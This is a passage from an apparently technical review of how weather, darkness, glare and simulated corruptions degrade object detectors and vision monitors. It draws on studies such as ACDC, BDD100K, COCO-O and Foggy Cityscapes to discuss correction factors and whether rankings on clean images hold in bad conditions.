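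Fog can make a test easier, because annotators may not be able to label the objects it hides. Suppose there are ten cars on a road, five near and five far. On a clear day, a monitor finds the five near cars and two of the far ones, so its recall is 70%. In fog, the annotators can see only six cars to label, and the monitor finds the five near ones. Its measured recall rises to 83%, although it found only half the cars on the road.

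ACDC's annotators reduced this problem by checking the original video and the clear image of the same place when they labelled hidden areas. This works well for buildings and road signs, but less well for cars and pedestrians, because they will be somewhere else in the clear image.

Mahin and colleagues' fog results also include losses that the average doesn't show. All five detectors did 9% to 13% worse at finding people. Faster R-CNN's score for cars rose slightly, but its precision for cars fell from 48% to 35%. Mahin and colleagues don't report the visibility in metres, so the fog may have been too thin to matter at the distances tested.

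A camera fixed above a road avoids some of these problems, because the place and viewing distance stay the same. For *The Impact of Weather, Lighting, and Camera Viewpoint on the Traffic Monitoring* (2026), Elshebli, Erdos and colleagues filmed a highway in Győr, Hungary, from a pedestrian bridge. Using a phone with locked focus and exposure, they recorded for an hour in each condition from each of three positions. A YOLOv8s detector found the vehicles, and tracking software followed them from frame to frame and counted each one as it crossed a line. The researchers checked the results against their own counts from the video.

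The system's F1 score fell only slightly, from about 98% on clear days to 95–96% in fog, but the share of vehicles it missed rose from 1.3–2.4% to 4.3–5.4%. That share at least doubled at all three positions and tripled at two of them. The hourly averages also don't show short failures. At one position, precision fell to about 78% early in the hour and recovered as the fog thinned.

### Rain can cost almost nothing

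*Analysis of the Impact of Rain on Perception in Automated Vehicle Applications* (Brophy, Mullins and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,903 daytime images labelled as rainy with 27,365 without rain, all from BDD100K, a collection of American dashcam footage. The seven detectors tested were trained on general photographs, not on BDD100K.

Rain made almost no difference overall. Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 0.39 to 0.38, and YOLOv8m's rose from 0.311 to 0.313. Objects that were medium-sized in the picture generally became slightly easier to detect, while large ones became harder. The largest drop was in the detector RTMDet's score for large objects, which fell 13%, from 0.512 to 0.448.

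The researchers found less detail in the backgrounds of the rainy images and hypothesize that this made medium-sized objects stand out more. The decline for large objects is also unexplained, but they suspect that water hid parts of them.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 19% to 35% losses in Mahin and colleagues' study unless something besides the presence of rain explains part of the difference. The change of country may contribute, and so may the strength of the rain. BDD100K's "rainy" label covers drizzle, downpours, a windscreen covered in drops and wet roads after the rain has stopped, whereas ACDC's rain images were chosen to show intense rain. Averaging over all images labelled as rain can hide a severe loss in the worst few.

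The detectors also differed in their accuracy in dry weather. Even the best detector in the BDD100K comparison scored 0.39 in dry weather, so it was already failing on many difficult objects. It may have had fewer borderline detections to lose in the rain than a detector trained on road scenes. Neither study used matched pictures of the same scene in wet and dry weather.

Rain also had little effect on the Hungarian traffic camera by day, when its F1 score was at most 1.5 points lower than in clear weather. The camera was counting vehicles at short range in light to moderate rain, and its software could keep tracking a vehicle that the detector missed for a few frames.

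### Night depends on the lighting

At night, the Hungarian camera's F1 score rose to about 99% or higher, even in rain. Elshebli and colleagues attribute this to steady street lighting and lighter traffic. They filmed the daytime scenes in the morning rush hour, when vehicles often hid one another, and the night scenes between seven and eight in the evening. Because both the light and the traffic changed, the results don't show that darkness makes vehicles easier to detect.

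The Swiss night scenes gave the opposite result, partly because of how the detector was trained. When Shapiro and colleagues trained their detector on clear and foggy ACDC images, it scored 32.3 on clear images and 21.8 at night, a loss of 33%. Training on all the conditions raised the night score to 25.6 and cut the loss to 21%. This comparison is fairer than the one for fog because the clear and night images came from the same camera mounting and both sets contained many difficult objects. But the validation set had only about a hundred night images, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

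Accuracy losses at night thus range from more than half, for a detector trained only on clear daytime images from the United States, to none, for one viewing a well-lit highway from above. Even for one detector, a single figure can't cover all night-time conditions, because much more light can reach a camera in a floodlit car park than on an unlit country road at the same hour.

### How severe must the weather be?

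Most tests give one score for each kind of weather, which doesn't show how accuracy changes as conditions worsen. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) looked for the point where detectors begin to fail. They took 100 ordinary images and added artificial fog, rain, snow, darkness, brightness, shadow or sun flare in steps of 2.5%, from none to the maximum. For each image, they recorded the lowest strength at which the detector's result differed from its result for the original.

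The detectors first failed at an average fog strength of 54% for Detectron2, 59% for YOLOv5s, 61% for YOLOv11s and 70% for Faster R-CNN. The averages ranged from 39% to 62% in rain and from only 13% to 37% in snow.

Pettersen and Zhu suggest that such averages could help set safe operating limits, but they acknowledge that the spread between images also matters. The spread was large for Faster R-CNN in fog, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. If the failures were normally distributed around the average, half the images would fail before the fog reached 70% and about one in six before it reached 52%, so a safe limit would have to be far below the average.

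The percentages are also software settings that do not correspond to metres of visibility or millimetres of rain. Confidence fell sharply for all the detectors at the first 2.5% of artificial snow, then recovered as the snow got heavier, which the researchers attribute to the software. Artificial darkness had little effect until it was almost complete, with average first failures at 89% to 99%. But a dimmed daytime picture lacks the noise, motion blur and headlights of a real night.

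### Glare is the least measured condition

Researchers can't calculate the accuracy lost to glare from the labels in ACDC or BDD100K, because ACDC has no set of glare images and BDD100K has no weather label for glare. A BDD100K picture taken facing a low sun can count as clear daytime, so the "clean" scores may already include some glare.

The available evidence comes mostly from single scenes and artificial effects. *PaniCar* (2025) used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a vehicle with emergency lights. A detector called SSD found the vehicle with a confidence of 0.98 when the lights were off, but only 0.03 in an image with the lights on, far below any usual operating threshold. Confidence rose and fell with the flashing, so a detector could find the vehicle in one frame and lose it in the next. The effect was strongest in the dark. This pair of images shows that glare can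 make a detector fail completely, but not how often this happens.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports driving-simulator tests in which small changes in the sun's height strongly affected detection of a stop sign. In the worst case, with the sun directly ahead of the car, the detectors gave no reliable result. The researchers had also altered the sign to confuse the detectors, so glare was not the only cause.

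Pettersen and Zhu come closest to comparing detectors. With artificial sun flare, three detectors first failed at an average strength of 50% to 55%, and Faster R-CNN first failed at 84%. Detectron2's results varied more for flare than for any other condition, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. Flare may do the most harm when it falls on the object, which would explain this variation. If so, a small change in the position of the sun or the camera could determine whether the monitor works, and an average loss from glare would be especially uninformative.

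### Is there a correction factor?

It would be convenient if buyers could multiply a monitor's clean accuracy by a standard factor, such as 0.8 for rain or 0.5 for night. The studies of real images imply the following factors, found by dividing each degraded score by the clean score:

| Study | Fog | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahin and colleagues, five detectors | 0.97–1.07 | 0.65–0.81 | 0.37–0.50 |
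| Shapiro and colleagues, detector trained on all conditions | 1.64 | 1.12 | 0.79 |
| Brophy and colleagues, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8m | not tested | 0.97 and 1.01 | not tested |
| Elshebli and colleagues, fixed camera | 0.98 | 0.98–1.00 | 1.01–1.02 |

The studies use different scores, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the factors for night range from 0.37 to 1.02, which is too wide a gap for the choice of score to explain. A buyer who applied the lowest factor to the Hungarian camera would reject a system that worked well, while applying the highest to an unlit road could lead a buyer to expect a monitor to find most pedestrians when it would miss most of them.

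Separate factors for each type of object would help, but they would still depend on distance and on how severe the conditions are. Suppose a monitor finds every vehicle that keeps at least 10% of its contrast and misses all others. By the Koschmieder model, it can detect vehicles up to about 154 m away when visibility is 200 m, and up to about 77 m away when visibility is 100 m. On a road with vehicles spread evenly over 300 m, its recall falls from 100% on a clear day to 51% in the thinner fog and 26% in the thicker fog. In a yard where every vehicle is within 50 m, its recall stays at 100% in both fogs, so the same monitor needs factors ranging from 0.26 to 1.

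Clean accuracy alone therefore can't predict how well a detector will perform in bad conditions. A loss measured elsewhere is a reasonable guide only if the objects, distances, lighting and severity of the conditions are similar to those at the buyer's site, and the detector was trained similarly. There are hardly any measurements of the loss caused by glare.

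## Does the model with the best clean score stay best in degraded conditions?

The model with the best clean score usually stays best if its lead is large. In tests of hundreds of models, those with much higher clean accuracy tend to do better on unfamiliar images too, though nearly all lose accuracy. Among models with similar clean scores, the clean ranking is a much less reliable guide, and in some conditions it is unrelated to the degraded ranking or is reversed. A buyer can therefore use clean accuracy to reject weak monitors but not to choose among the good ones.

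### Accuracy on the line

Much of the research on this question starts from *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), in which Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to older methods such as random forests. The models in each comparison learned from the same kind of images. The researchers measured each model's accuracy on two test sets, one like the training images and one that differed from them in some way, and plotted the two accuracies against each other with one point per model.

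If the best models on clean images are also the best on the other images, the points rise from left to right. In many of the comparisons, they fell almost exactly on a line. R² is the share of the variation in the score on the other images that the line accounts for, so 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means that clean accuracy doesn't help predict that score.

| Training images | Second test set | Models | R² |
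|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | New photographs collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same kind of photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same kind of photographs with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras at new sites | 66 | 0.881 |
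| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new sites | 63 | 0.536 |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats and aeroplanes. On this collection, a line relating clean accuracy to accuracy under artificial snow, frost, spatter or defocus also fitted closely, with an R² of at least 0.94. Training a model for longer, changing its size or giving it more images of the same kind changed both accuracies but kept the model on the same line.

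The wildlife cameras are the closest match to a fixed security camera, and they gave the loosest fits in the table, partly because many of the 182 animal classes appear in ten or fewer test pictures. Models pretrained on ImageNet also followed a different line from models trained only on wildlife pictures.

### From clean to degraded accuracy

The points form a straight line only after a change of scale. The probit function, written Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. The change from 98% to 99% therefore counts for much more than the change from 50% to 51%. On this scale, the line is

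Φ⁻¹(degraded accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + b

where a is its slope and b its offset. Suppose that for some kind of fog a is 1 and b is −0.8. Four models would then score as follows:

| Clean accuracy | Probit | Probit minus 0.8 | Accuracy in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.48 | 68% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.84 | 80% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.53 | 94% |

The order of the models stays the same, as it must whenever a is positive, but the gaps between them change. The model with 99% clean accuracy leads the one with 95% by 4 points on clean images and by 14 points in fog. A small lead near the top of the clean scale can therefore become a much larger one in bad weather, provided that the models lie on the line.

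The formula can also forecast the level of accuracy, but only after someone has measured a and b for the condition. With a at 0.5 and b at 0, a model with 95% clean accuracy would score 79%, nearly the same as before, but one with 99% would score only 88%. Testing a single model in fog therefore isn't enough to determine the line, which takes several models of different quality and labelled images from that fog (or an estimate based on how often the models agree). A new density of fog, a new camera or a new site may need new measurements of a and b.

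### Why the points form a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory in which a model turns each image into one number, positive for "pedestrian" and negative for "no pedestrian". Across images of pedestrians, the number follows a bell curve, and the model makes a mistake whenever the number falls below zero. The probit of the model's accuracy on these images is then the curve's mean divided by its standard deviation.

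Suppose bad weather multiplies this average by α and the spread by γ for every model. Each model's probit is then multiplied by α/γ, so all the models lie on a line with that slope. A fog that halved the contrast and left the spread unchanged would give a slope of 0.5, as in the example above, where 95% became 79%.

The theory also allows the weather to change the images in a further, random way. When there are many pixels or features, a random change has little effect on any one model's score, and the forecast error falls as one over the square root of their number. The proof requires two conditions that often fail in practice. The models' training must not depend on how the test images will differ, and the spread must grow by the same factor in every direction, for fine detail as much as for broad areas of light and dark.

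### Noise affects some models more than others

With random noise, the spread doesn't grow evenly. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 pictures, R² fell to 0.44. In ordinary photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be light or dark together, so most of the variation lies in broad areas. Independent noise adds proportionally far more variation to the fine detail. A model that depends on fine texture can lose much more accuracy than one that depends on outlines, even if they were equally accurate before.

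The researchers checked this by adding noise with the same pattern of variation as the photographs themselves. R² rose to 0.93.

This is a reason to be wary of clean rankings at night. Photon noise in a dark image also varies independently from pixel to pixel, so darkness may reorder models more than fog does. That is only an inference, and two findings count against relying on it heavily. The same artificial effects gave closer fits on the larger ImageNet images, and the five detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested at night kept their daytime order except in one place.

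### Equal clean scores can hide large differences

The most striking exception comes from medicine. Miller and colleagues trained models to recognise tumours in small patches of tissue from three hospitals, then tested them on patches from another hospital, which stained and scanned its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, the level of chance, to 95% on the new one. The R² between accuracy on the familiar hospitals and accuracy on the new one was 0.40.

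D'Amour and colleagues call the underlying problem underspecification, in a 2020 paper that Miller and colleagues cite. Training data often allows many solutions that score equally well on clean images. One pedestrian detector might rely mainly on outlines and another on the colour of clothes and skin. Both could do equally well in a daytime test, but the second would lose its main cue on a black-and-white night camera. The clean data doesn't determine which solution a model learns, so incidental choices made during training can decide it.

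Chance in training doesn't fully explain the weak correlation on the hospital slides, however. Miller and colleagues trained each model ten times and averaged the results, and R² barely changed, at 0.39. It rose to 0.77 when they stopped each model's training at its best score on held-out patches from the familiar hospitals. Randomly varying the colours of the training patches, to imitate differences between hospitals, also gave 0.77, and averaging ten runs with varied colours raised it to 0.95. All the models trained this way had fairly high clean accuracy, so it is unclear whether less accurate models would follow the same line.

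The new hospital's test set may also have been less informative than its size suggests, because its 85,054 patches came from only ten slides and patches from one slide look alike. To test the effect of this, the researchers built CIFAR-10.2 test sets of 10,000 pictures by altering copies of a smaller number of originals. With one or two originals per class, the points were widely scattered. R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as they used more originals. A fog test with thousands of frames from one camera on one morning has the same weakness, and the model that scores best on it may not score best on another foggy day.

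A poor clean test can also make clean scores less predictive. In an earlier version of the wildlife collection, a random split put some pictures from the same burst in both the training set and the clean test set. Clean accuracy was a far worse guide to accuracy at new sites in that version than in the later one. Many pretrained models had nearly the same high clean score but very different scores at the new sites.

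### Wrong labels and shortcuts can reverse the order

In some experiments, the models with the best clean accuracy were the worst on shifted images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this result by combining wrong labels with misleading clues. They used satellite images in which the type of building or land was linked to the region of the world, a clue that no longer helped on the shifted images. They also gave each training image a random label with a probability of 0.5, and trained more than 400 models with different designs and settings.

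Among models that had learned every training label, including the wrong ones, higher clean accuracy was associated with lower shifted accuracy. To reproduce a wrong label, a model has to memorise something irrelevant about the picture. According to Sanyal and colleagues, the resulting sensitivity to irrelevant features does little harm while new pictures resemble the training set, but causes errors once those features change. In a simplified version of the problem, adding training data kept raising clean accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy, because a larger set with the same share of wrong labels contains more of them to memorise.

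Real collections of smoke or pedestrian images also contain wrong labels, but a rate near this one would be unusual. The reversal also needed all three ingredients. With correct labels, the relation was positive despite the misleading clue. It was also positive, though weaker, when training stopped early or the models were too small to memorise the errors. A buyer can reasonably ask a supplier how it checked its labels and when it stopped training.

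Misleading clues like this are often called shortcuts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, which learns to call any animal on grass a cow. The shortcut raises clean accuracy and fails only when a camel stands on grass. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular test sets contain too few such reversals to penalise models that use shortcuts, which they think partly explains the close fits.

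### One test set can contain opposite rankings

The average over a varied test set can also hide a group of images on which the ranking reverses. Suppose a night test has 840 images with street lighting and 160 without. Monitor A, which is better on clean images, is right on 90% of the lit images and 30% of the unlit ones. Monitor B is right on 82% of the lit images and 45% of the unlit ones. Monitor A has the higher overall accuracy, 80% to 76%, but B would be the better choice for an unlit site.

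Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups using up to 4,200 models per collection. For one collection, of wildlife camera pictures, they trained the models on three sites and tested them on a fourth. Clean and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 across all the pictures from the fourth site. (A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise together perfectly, and −1 that one falls as the other rises.) For a group of about 1,000 of these pictures, 16% of the total, the correlation was −0.77. The researchers' examples from this group show partly hidden animals and infrared views, while their examples from outside it show centred animals in daylight.

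That result is worrying because choosing a monitor for use at night is a similar problem. The likely explanation is that the models gained clean accuracy by relying on features found in daylight pictures but not in infrared ones.

The researchers used a computer search to find the pictures with the most negative correlation, and a long enough search might turn up some by luck. To guard against this, they chose the pictures with one set of models and calculated the correlation with others. The correlation stayed negative even when the two sets of models had entirely different designs, although its strength changed. These were not simply the hardest pictures, because the correlation was close to zero on the pictures that most models got wrong.

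But the search shows only that such groups exist, not how often a buyer's site will match one. The groups ranged from 6% of the images in a collection of drawings and photographs to about three-quarters of those in a collection of chest X-rays. When groups are chosen in advance, accuracy within them can still follow clean accuracy. In Miller and colleagues' satellite test, accuracy in the worst region followed clean accuracy as closely as average accuracy did.

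Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, raise a different objection, that researchers often compare models that are too similar. Models trained in much the same way tend to learn the same features and differ mainly in how well they learn them, so their scores fall on a line. The comparison then leaves out models that rely on other features and give up a little clean accuracy to do better elsewhere. When Teney and colleagues examined a more varied set of models, they found that on several real datasets, higher clean accuracy went with lower accuracy elsewhere.

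They first obtained this variety with a special training method that no supplier would use, but later added experiments without it. The search by Salaudeen and colleagues gives a better reason to trust the general tendency. Its thousands of models varied widely in design, pretraining and settings, yet still showed strong positive correlations over whole test sets. The tendency therefore looks real for models trained in ordinary ways, but it depends on current training practice as well as on the images, and could weaken as that practice changes.

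### Object detectors on COCO-O

Most of these experiments used classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, but most vision monitors use detectors. *COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested more than 100 detectors trained to find 80 types of everyday object in COCO, a standard collection of photographs. The test used 6,782 new images from the internet, showing the same types of object in bad weather or as paintings, cartoons, sketches, tattoos and handmade models.

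They fitted a line to 11 older detectors and found that a detector's score on the new images was typically about 0.45 times its clean score. Effective robustness is how far a detector lies above that line:

effective robustness = COCO-O score − 0.45 × COCO score

DETR, for example, scored 42.0 on clean images. The line predicts 18.9 on COCO-O, but it scored 17.1, so its effective robustness was −1.8. (These scores are mean average precision with stricter overlap rules than mAP50, on a scale of 0 to 100.)

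Only 961 of the images show rain, snow or fog, and these were the easiest of the six kinds. Mao and colleagues give separate weather scores for some detectors. In the table, the name after "with" is the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image.

| Detector | Clean score | All COCO-O images | Weather images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with PVTv2-B2 | 45.6 | 24.9 | 37.8 |
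| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 18.5 | 30.2 |
| Faster R-CNN with Swin-T | 42.5 | 21.1 | 34.2 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 17.1 | 30.0 |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 | 39.4 | 19.1 | 30.3 |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 16.4 | 25.1 |

The best and worst detectors on clean images were also the best and worst in bad weather, but the order of the others changed a good deal. Deformable DETR led Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 by 5 points on clean images but had no lead in bad weather. DETR and Faster R-CNN with Swin-T were half a point apart on clean images and 4 points apart in bad weather.

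Changing the backbone helped much more than changing the later parts of the detector. Both versions of DETR fell below the line. This surprised the researchers because similar transformer designs had done well in tests of classifiers. They suspect DETR's way of locating objects depends too heavily on its training data, but did not establish the cause.

A detector with high effective robustness isn't necessarily a good monitor. YOLACT, a fast detector, had higher effective robustness than a version of Cascade Mask R-CNN (3.2 points against 2.2) but scored lower on COCO-O (16.8 against 25.5). Effective robustness helps researchers tell whether a training method does more than raise clean accuracy, but a buyer should care about the score in degraded conditions.

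### How training moves a model off the line

The detectors whose COCO-O scores differed most from those expected from their clean scores had trained on far more data. GLIP-L, which trained on huge numbers of images paired with text, ranked 25th of 53 recent detectors on clean images but third on COCO-O. It scored 51.4 on clean images and 48.0 on COCO-O, which was 25 points higher than expected from its clean score. A version of Cascade Mask R-CNN scored slightly higher on clean images, at 51.9, but only 25.5 on COCO-O.

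GLIP-L also processed just one image every two seconds in the researchers' tests. That would be fast enough for a hilltop smoke camera that takes a picture every minute, but too slow for a car.

Mao and colleagues caution that such detectors may do well because their training data already included sketches, cartoons and bad weather. This matters to a scientist who wants to know whether a model can cope with something new. A buyer may care only that a monitor works in fog, but can't tell from the clean scores which monitors were trained on such images.

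Pretraining on more data doesn't always have this effect. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy on satellite images but left the models on the same line, while on wildlife camera images it moved them to a different one. Miller and colleagues suggest that the models learned from ImageNet to recognise objects from many viewpoints, which helps with a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, because those are all taken from directly above. If that is right, extra data helps most when it contains the kind of variation the monitor will encounter, so even many more sunny photographs may do little for performance in fog.

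Improvements in clean accuracy can also carry over to bad weather to different degrees. Mao and colleagues tested two kinds of extra pretraining on Faster R-CNN. Pretraining its backbone on a larger version of ImageNet raised the clean score from 37.4 to 38.9, and pretraining the whole detector on another large collection raised it to 42.1. Both versions scored 30.1 on the weather images.

Later training can undo some of the benefit of pretraining. Miller and colleagues describe concurrent research in which pretrained models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness as they adapted to a specific task. A supplier that adapts a broad model to a customer's clear daytime footage could therefore improve the model's clean score but reduce its advantage in bad weather.

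Training on degraded images, which raised bad-weather scores in the tests by Ngu and colleagues and by Shapiro and colleagues, is the most direct way to lift a model above the line, but it can also lower the clean score. When Miller and colleagues simulated this with their simple theory, adding some training data that resembled the shifted test made the models better on that test and worse on the clean one. Mao and colleagues found the same trade-off in a real detector, a version of Faster R-CNN trained on pictures repainted in different artistic styles. It lost 0.7 points on clean images and gained 4.0 on COCO-O, from 16.4 to 20.4, so a buyer who compared only clean scores would have picked the version that did worse on COCO-O.

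A supplier's claim that a model is "robust" needs checking, because the word can mean several things. RobustDet, a training method meant to resist deliberate attacks, cut one detector's clean score from 42.0 to 31.0 and its COCO-O score from 18.7 to 13.7. Det-AdvProp, which also trains on deliberately altered images, improved both scores slightly. Ordinary ways of varying the training images also differ in value. Removing a technique that blends pairs of pictures lowered another detector's COCO-O score by 2.1 points, while removing random colour changes lowered it by 0.3.

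### Newer and larger models

Larger models usually keep more of their accuracy on shifted images, but this seems to follow from their better clean accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested image classifiers on gradually stronger shifts and found that clean and shifted accuracy were correlated. Larger versions of the same model lost less accuracy, but size made no further difference after adjusting for clean accuracy, as one would expect if the models fell along a single line relating clean to shifted accuracy.

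Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, can often do a task without being trained for it. Salaudeen and colleagues tested such models on the groups of pictures where ordinary models with higher clean accuracy had tended to do worse, and found no such reversal. The correlations between clean accuracy and accuracy on these groups ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, with 0.84 for the wildlife cameras.

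The researchers warn against treating this strong correlation between clean and degraded scores as proof of robustness, though it looks encouraging for anyone choosing a general model as a monitor. The models were not trained specifically on either the clean or the difficult pictures, so both sets may be equally unlike their training data. Alternatively, since many of the collections are public, the training data may have included both. In either case, the "clean" test no longer represents the data the model learned from, which makes a strong correlation less surprising.

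General models can still lose a great deal of accuracy. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o scored 86.7 on familiar kinds of image, 74.9 on an easier set of unusual images and 58.9 on a harder set. The differences between GPT-4o and a Gemini model were small enough that the choice of images determined which scored higher. Gemini scored higher on the easier set (77.3 to 74.9), lower on the harder one (57.0 to 58.9), and 0.3 points higher on a larger version of the harder set.

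The instructions given to a general model can matter more than the choice of model. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4o's score on familiar images from 86.7 to 70.8. It raised Gemini's score from 57.0 to 68.9 on the harder set of unusual images but lowered it from 77.3 to 68.6 on the easier set. Anyone comparing general models as monitors should therefore test each one with the exact instructions it will use.

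### Choosing between two good models

A close fit across a wide range of models is little help in ranking two that are nearly equal. For example, if a hypothetical set of models had fog accuracies with a standard deviation of 1 on the probit scale (roughly the distance from 50% to 84%), an R² of 0.99 would still leave a typical error of 0.1 around the fitted line. For a model that scores about 80% in fog, that is nearly 3 percentage points.

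Suppose that the line has a slope of 1 and that the errors follow a bell curve. If one monitor has 97% clean accuracy and another has 95%, the first would also be more accurate in fog about 95% of the time. If their clean scores are 95.5% and 95%, that figure falls to about 64%, which isn't much better than chance. R² also falls when the models' accuracies are closer together. If accuracy varied only a tenth as much, errors of the same size would reduce R² from 0.99 to about 0.5.

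In the COCO-O results, clean scores predict the ranking under shifted conditions less well among detectors with similar clean scores. Over all 53 recent detectors, the rank correlation between clean and COCO-O scores, calculated from the published table, is about 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. Among the 12 detectors with clean scores between 50 and 54, it is about 0.57, and their COCO-O scores range from 24.8 to 48.0. Buyers mostly choose within a narrow band like this one because they have already ruled out the weak products.

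Another measurement might distinguish models with similar clean accuracy. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how well the reasoning steps of eight vision-language models matched the images. Whenever two models were within 1% of each other in accuracy, the one with better-grounded steps lost 4% to 7% less on out-of-distribution tests. With so few models and only three benchmarks, this is early evidence, and none of it concerns weather. The measurement also requires a model that writes out its reasoning, which an ordinary detector doesn't do.

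A practical approach for most buyers is to draw up a shortlist from clean scores, then test each monitor on the same labelled images from the conditions the buyer expects. The shortlist should include any monitor whose supplier trained it on bad-weather images, even if its clean score is a point or two lower.

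## Can simulated weather and laboratory tests stand in for real bad conditions?

Simulated weather and laboratory tests can expose a vision monitor's faults and help a buyer compare models, but they are a poor basis for predicting how it will perform outdoors. Testers use them because they can't produce real weather on demand. *FogDrive* (2026) points out that light, traffic and scenery change along with real fog, that testers can't control its density, and that there is usually no clear picture of the same scene for comparison. Simulation solves these problems, but it can leave out part of what makes the weather difficult.

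### How a corruption benchmark works

Researchers make a corruption benchmark by adding computed noise, blur, fog or similar effects to clean images and keeping the original labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the pattern that most later benchmarks follow. They applied 15 effects to the ImageNet test photographs, each at five strengths, producing 75 altered versions of every picture.

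| Group | Effects |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot (photon) noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

The list doesn't include rain, glare or night, although the noise effects imitate one feature of dark images. To simulate fog, the software generates random cloud-like patterns and lays them over the picture. The fog doesn't vary with distance, so it can hide a nearby pedestrian and leave a distant truck clear.

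Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 effects, because the benchmark is meant to test models on unfamiliar effects. A model's score for each effect is its total error across the five strengths, divided by the total error of AlexNet, an early neural network. ResNet-50, a later network, made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean photographs but averaged 77% on this measure, so it lost much of its advantage when the images were altered.

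Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) extended the method to detectors in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. They averaged a detector's precision score over all 15 effects at five strengths, then divided that average by its score on clean images to find the share it kept. Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its score on PASCAL VOC, which has fairly simple photographs, 50% on COCO, and 33% on Cityscapes, which has street scenes with many small objects.

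Such averages combine very different results. In *Object-Aware Domain Generalization for Object Detection*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) report that one ordinary detector scored 42.2 on clean Cityscapes images, 40.1 with elastic distortion, 29.8 in fog, 2.2 in snow and 0.5 with Gaussian noise. Its average was 15.4. A buyer who needs a camera for a foggy site would learn little from that average. The strength levels aren't comparable between effects either. Michaelis and colleagues found that fog changes pixel values a great deal but preserves local detail, while impulse noise changes only a few pixels and does far more damage.

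### Fog computed from distance

Adding more realistic fog requires knowing the distance to everything in the picture. In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, who later recorded ACDC, added such fog to Cityscapes. The original camera had two lenses, so software could estimate distance from the small shift between the left and right images. These estimates had errors and large holes. The researchers repaired them by dividing each image into about 2,000 patches of similar colour, treating each patch as a flat surface, and filling patches that lacked good data from similar ones nearby. They then used the Koschmieder model to add the fog.

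The resulting collection, Foggy Cityscapes, comes in five versions, with visibility from about 600 m down to 50 m. Michaelis and colleagues used three of them to test a Faster R-CNN trained on clear images. It kept 83% of its clean score at 600 m visibility, 69% at 300 m and 51% at 150 m. The streets, cars and camera were the same throughout, so the added fog must have caused these losses, which is harder to establish with real foggy images.

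The labels also come from the clear pictures, so they include cars that the fog hides. Scores would be inflated if annotators could label only the objects they can see. But at long distances, this method counts misses that no model could avoid.

The method assumes uniform fog in daylight. It also works badly on sunny pictures, whose sharp shadows and high contrast look wrong in fog. The researchers kept only overcast scenes in which the software had correctly taken the fog's brightness from the sky, which left 550 of the 3,475 carefully labelled images. Newer methods, such as the one by Mohamed and Huang, estimate distance from a single image and reduce the artefacts and colour errors of earlier methods.

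Adding fog to a finished picture also makes the noise too weak. Suppose a coat and a wall differ by 100 brightness steps in a clear picture with noise of 2 steps. At a distance where fog transmits 22% of the light, the software shrinks the difference to 22 steps and the noise to 0.44, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays at 50. A real camera would still add noise of about 2 steps, for a ratio of 11. Rounding to whole brightness steps adds back a little noise, but distant objects remain easier to detect in this artificial fog than in real fog.

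Some researchers check their simulations against real images. For *SynFog* (2024), the team photographed a colour chart in a small fog chamber, measured the fog's density with a laser, and compared the photographs with a virtual copy of the chamber. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, adjusts its artificial rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range found in real bad-weather photographs. The paper acknowledges that this checks appearance and doesn't show whether the models would rank in the same order in real weather.

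### Artificial effects compared with real weather

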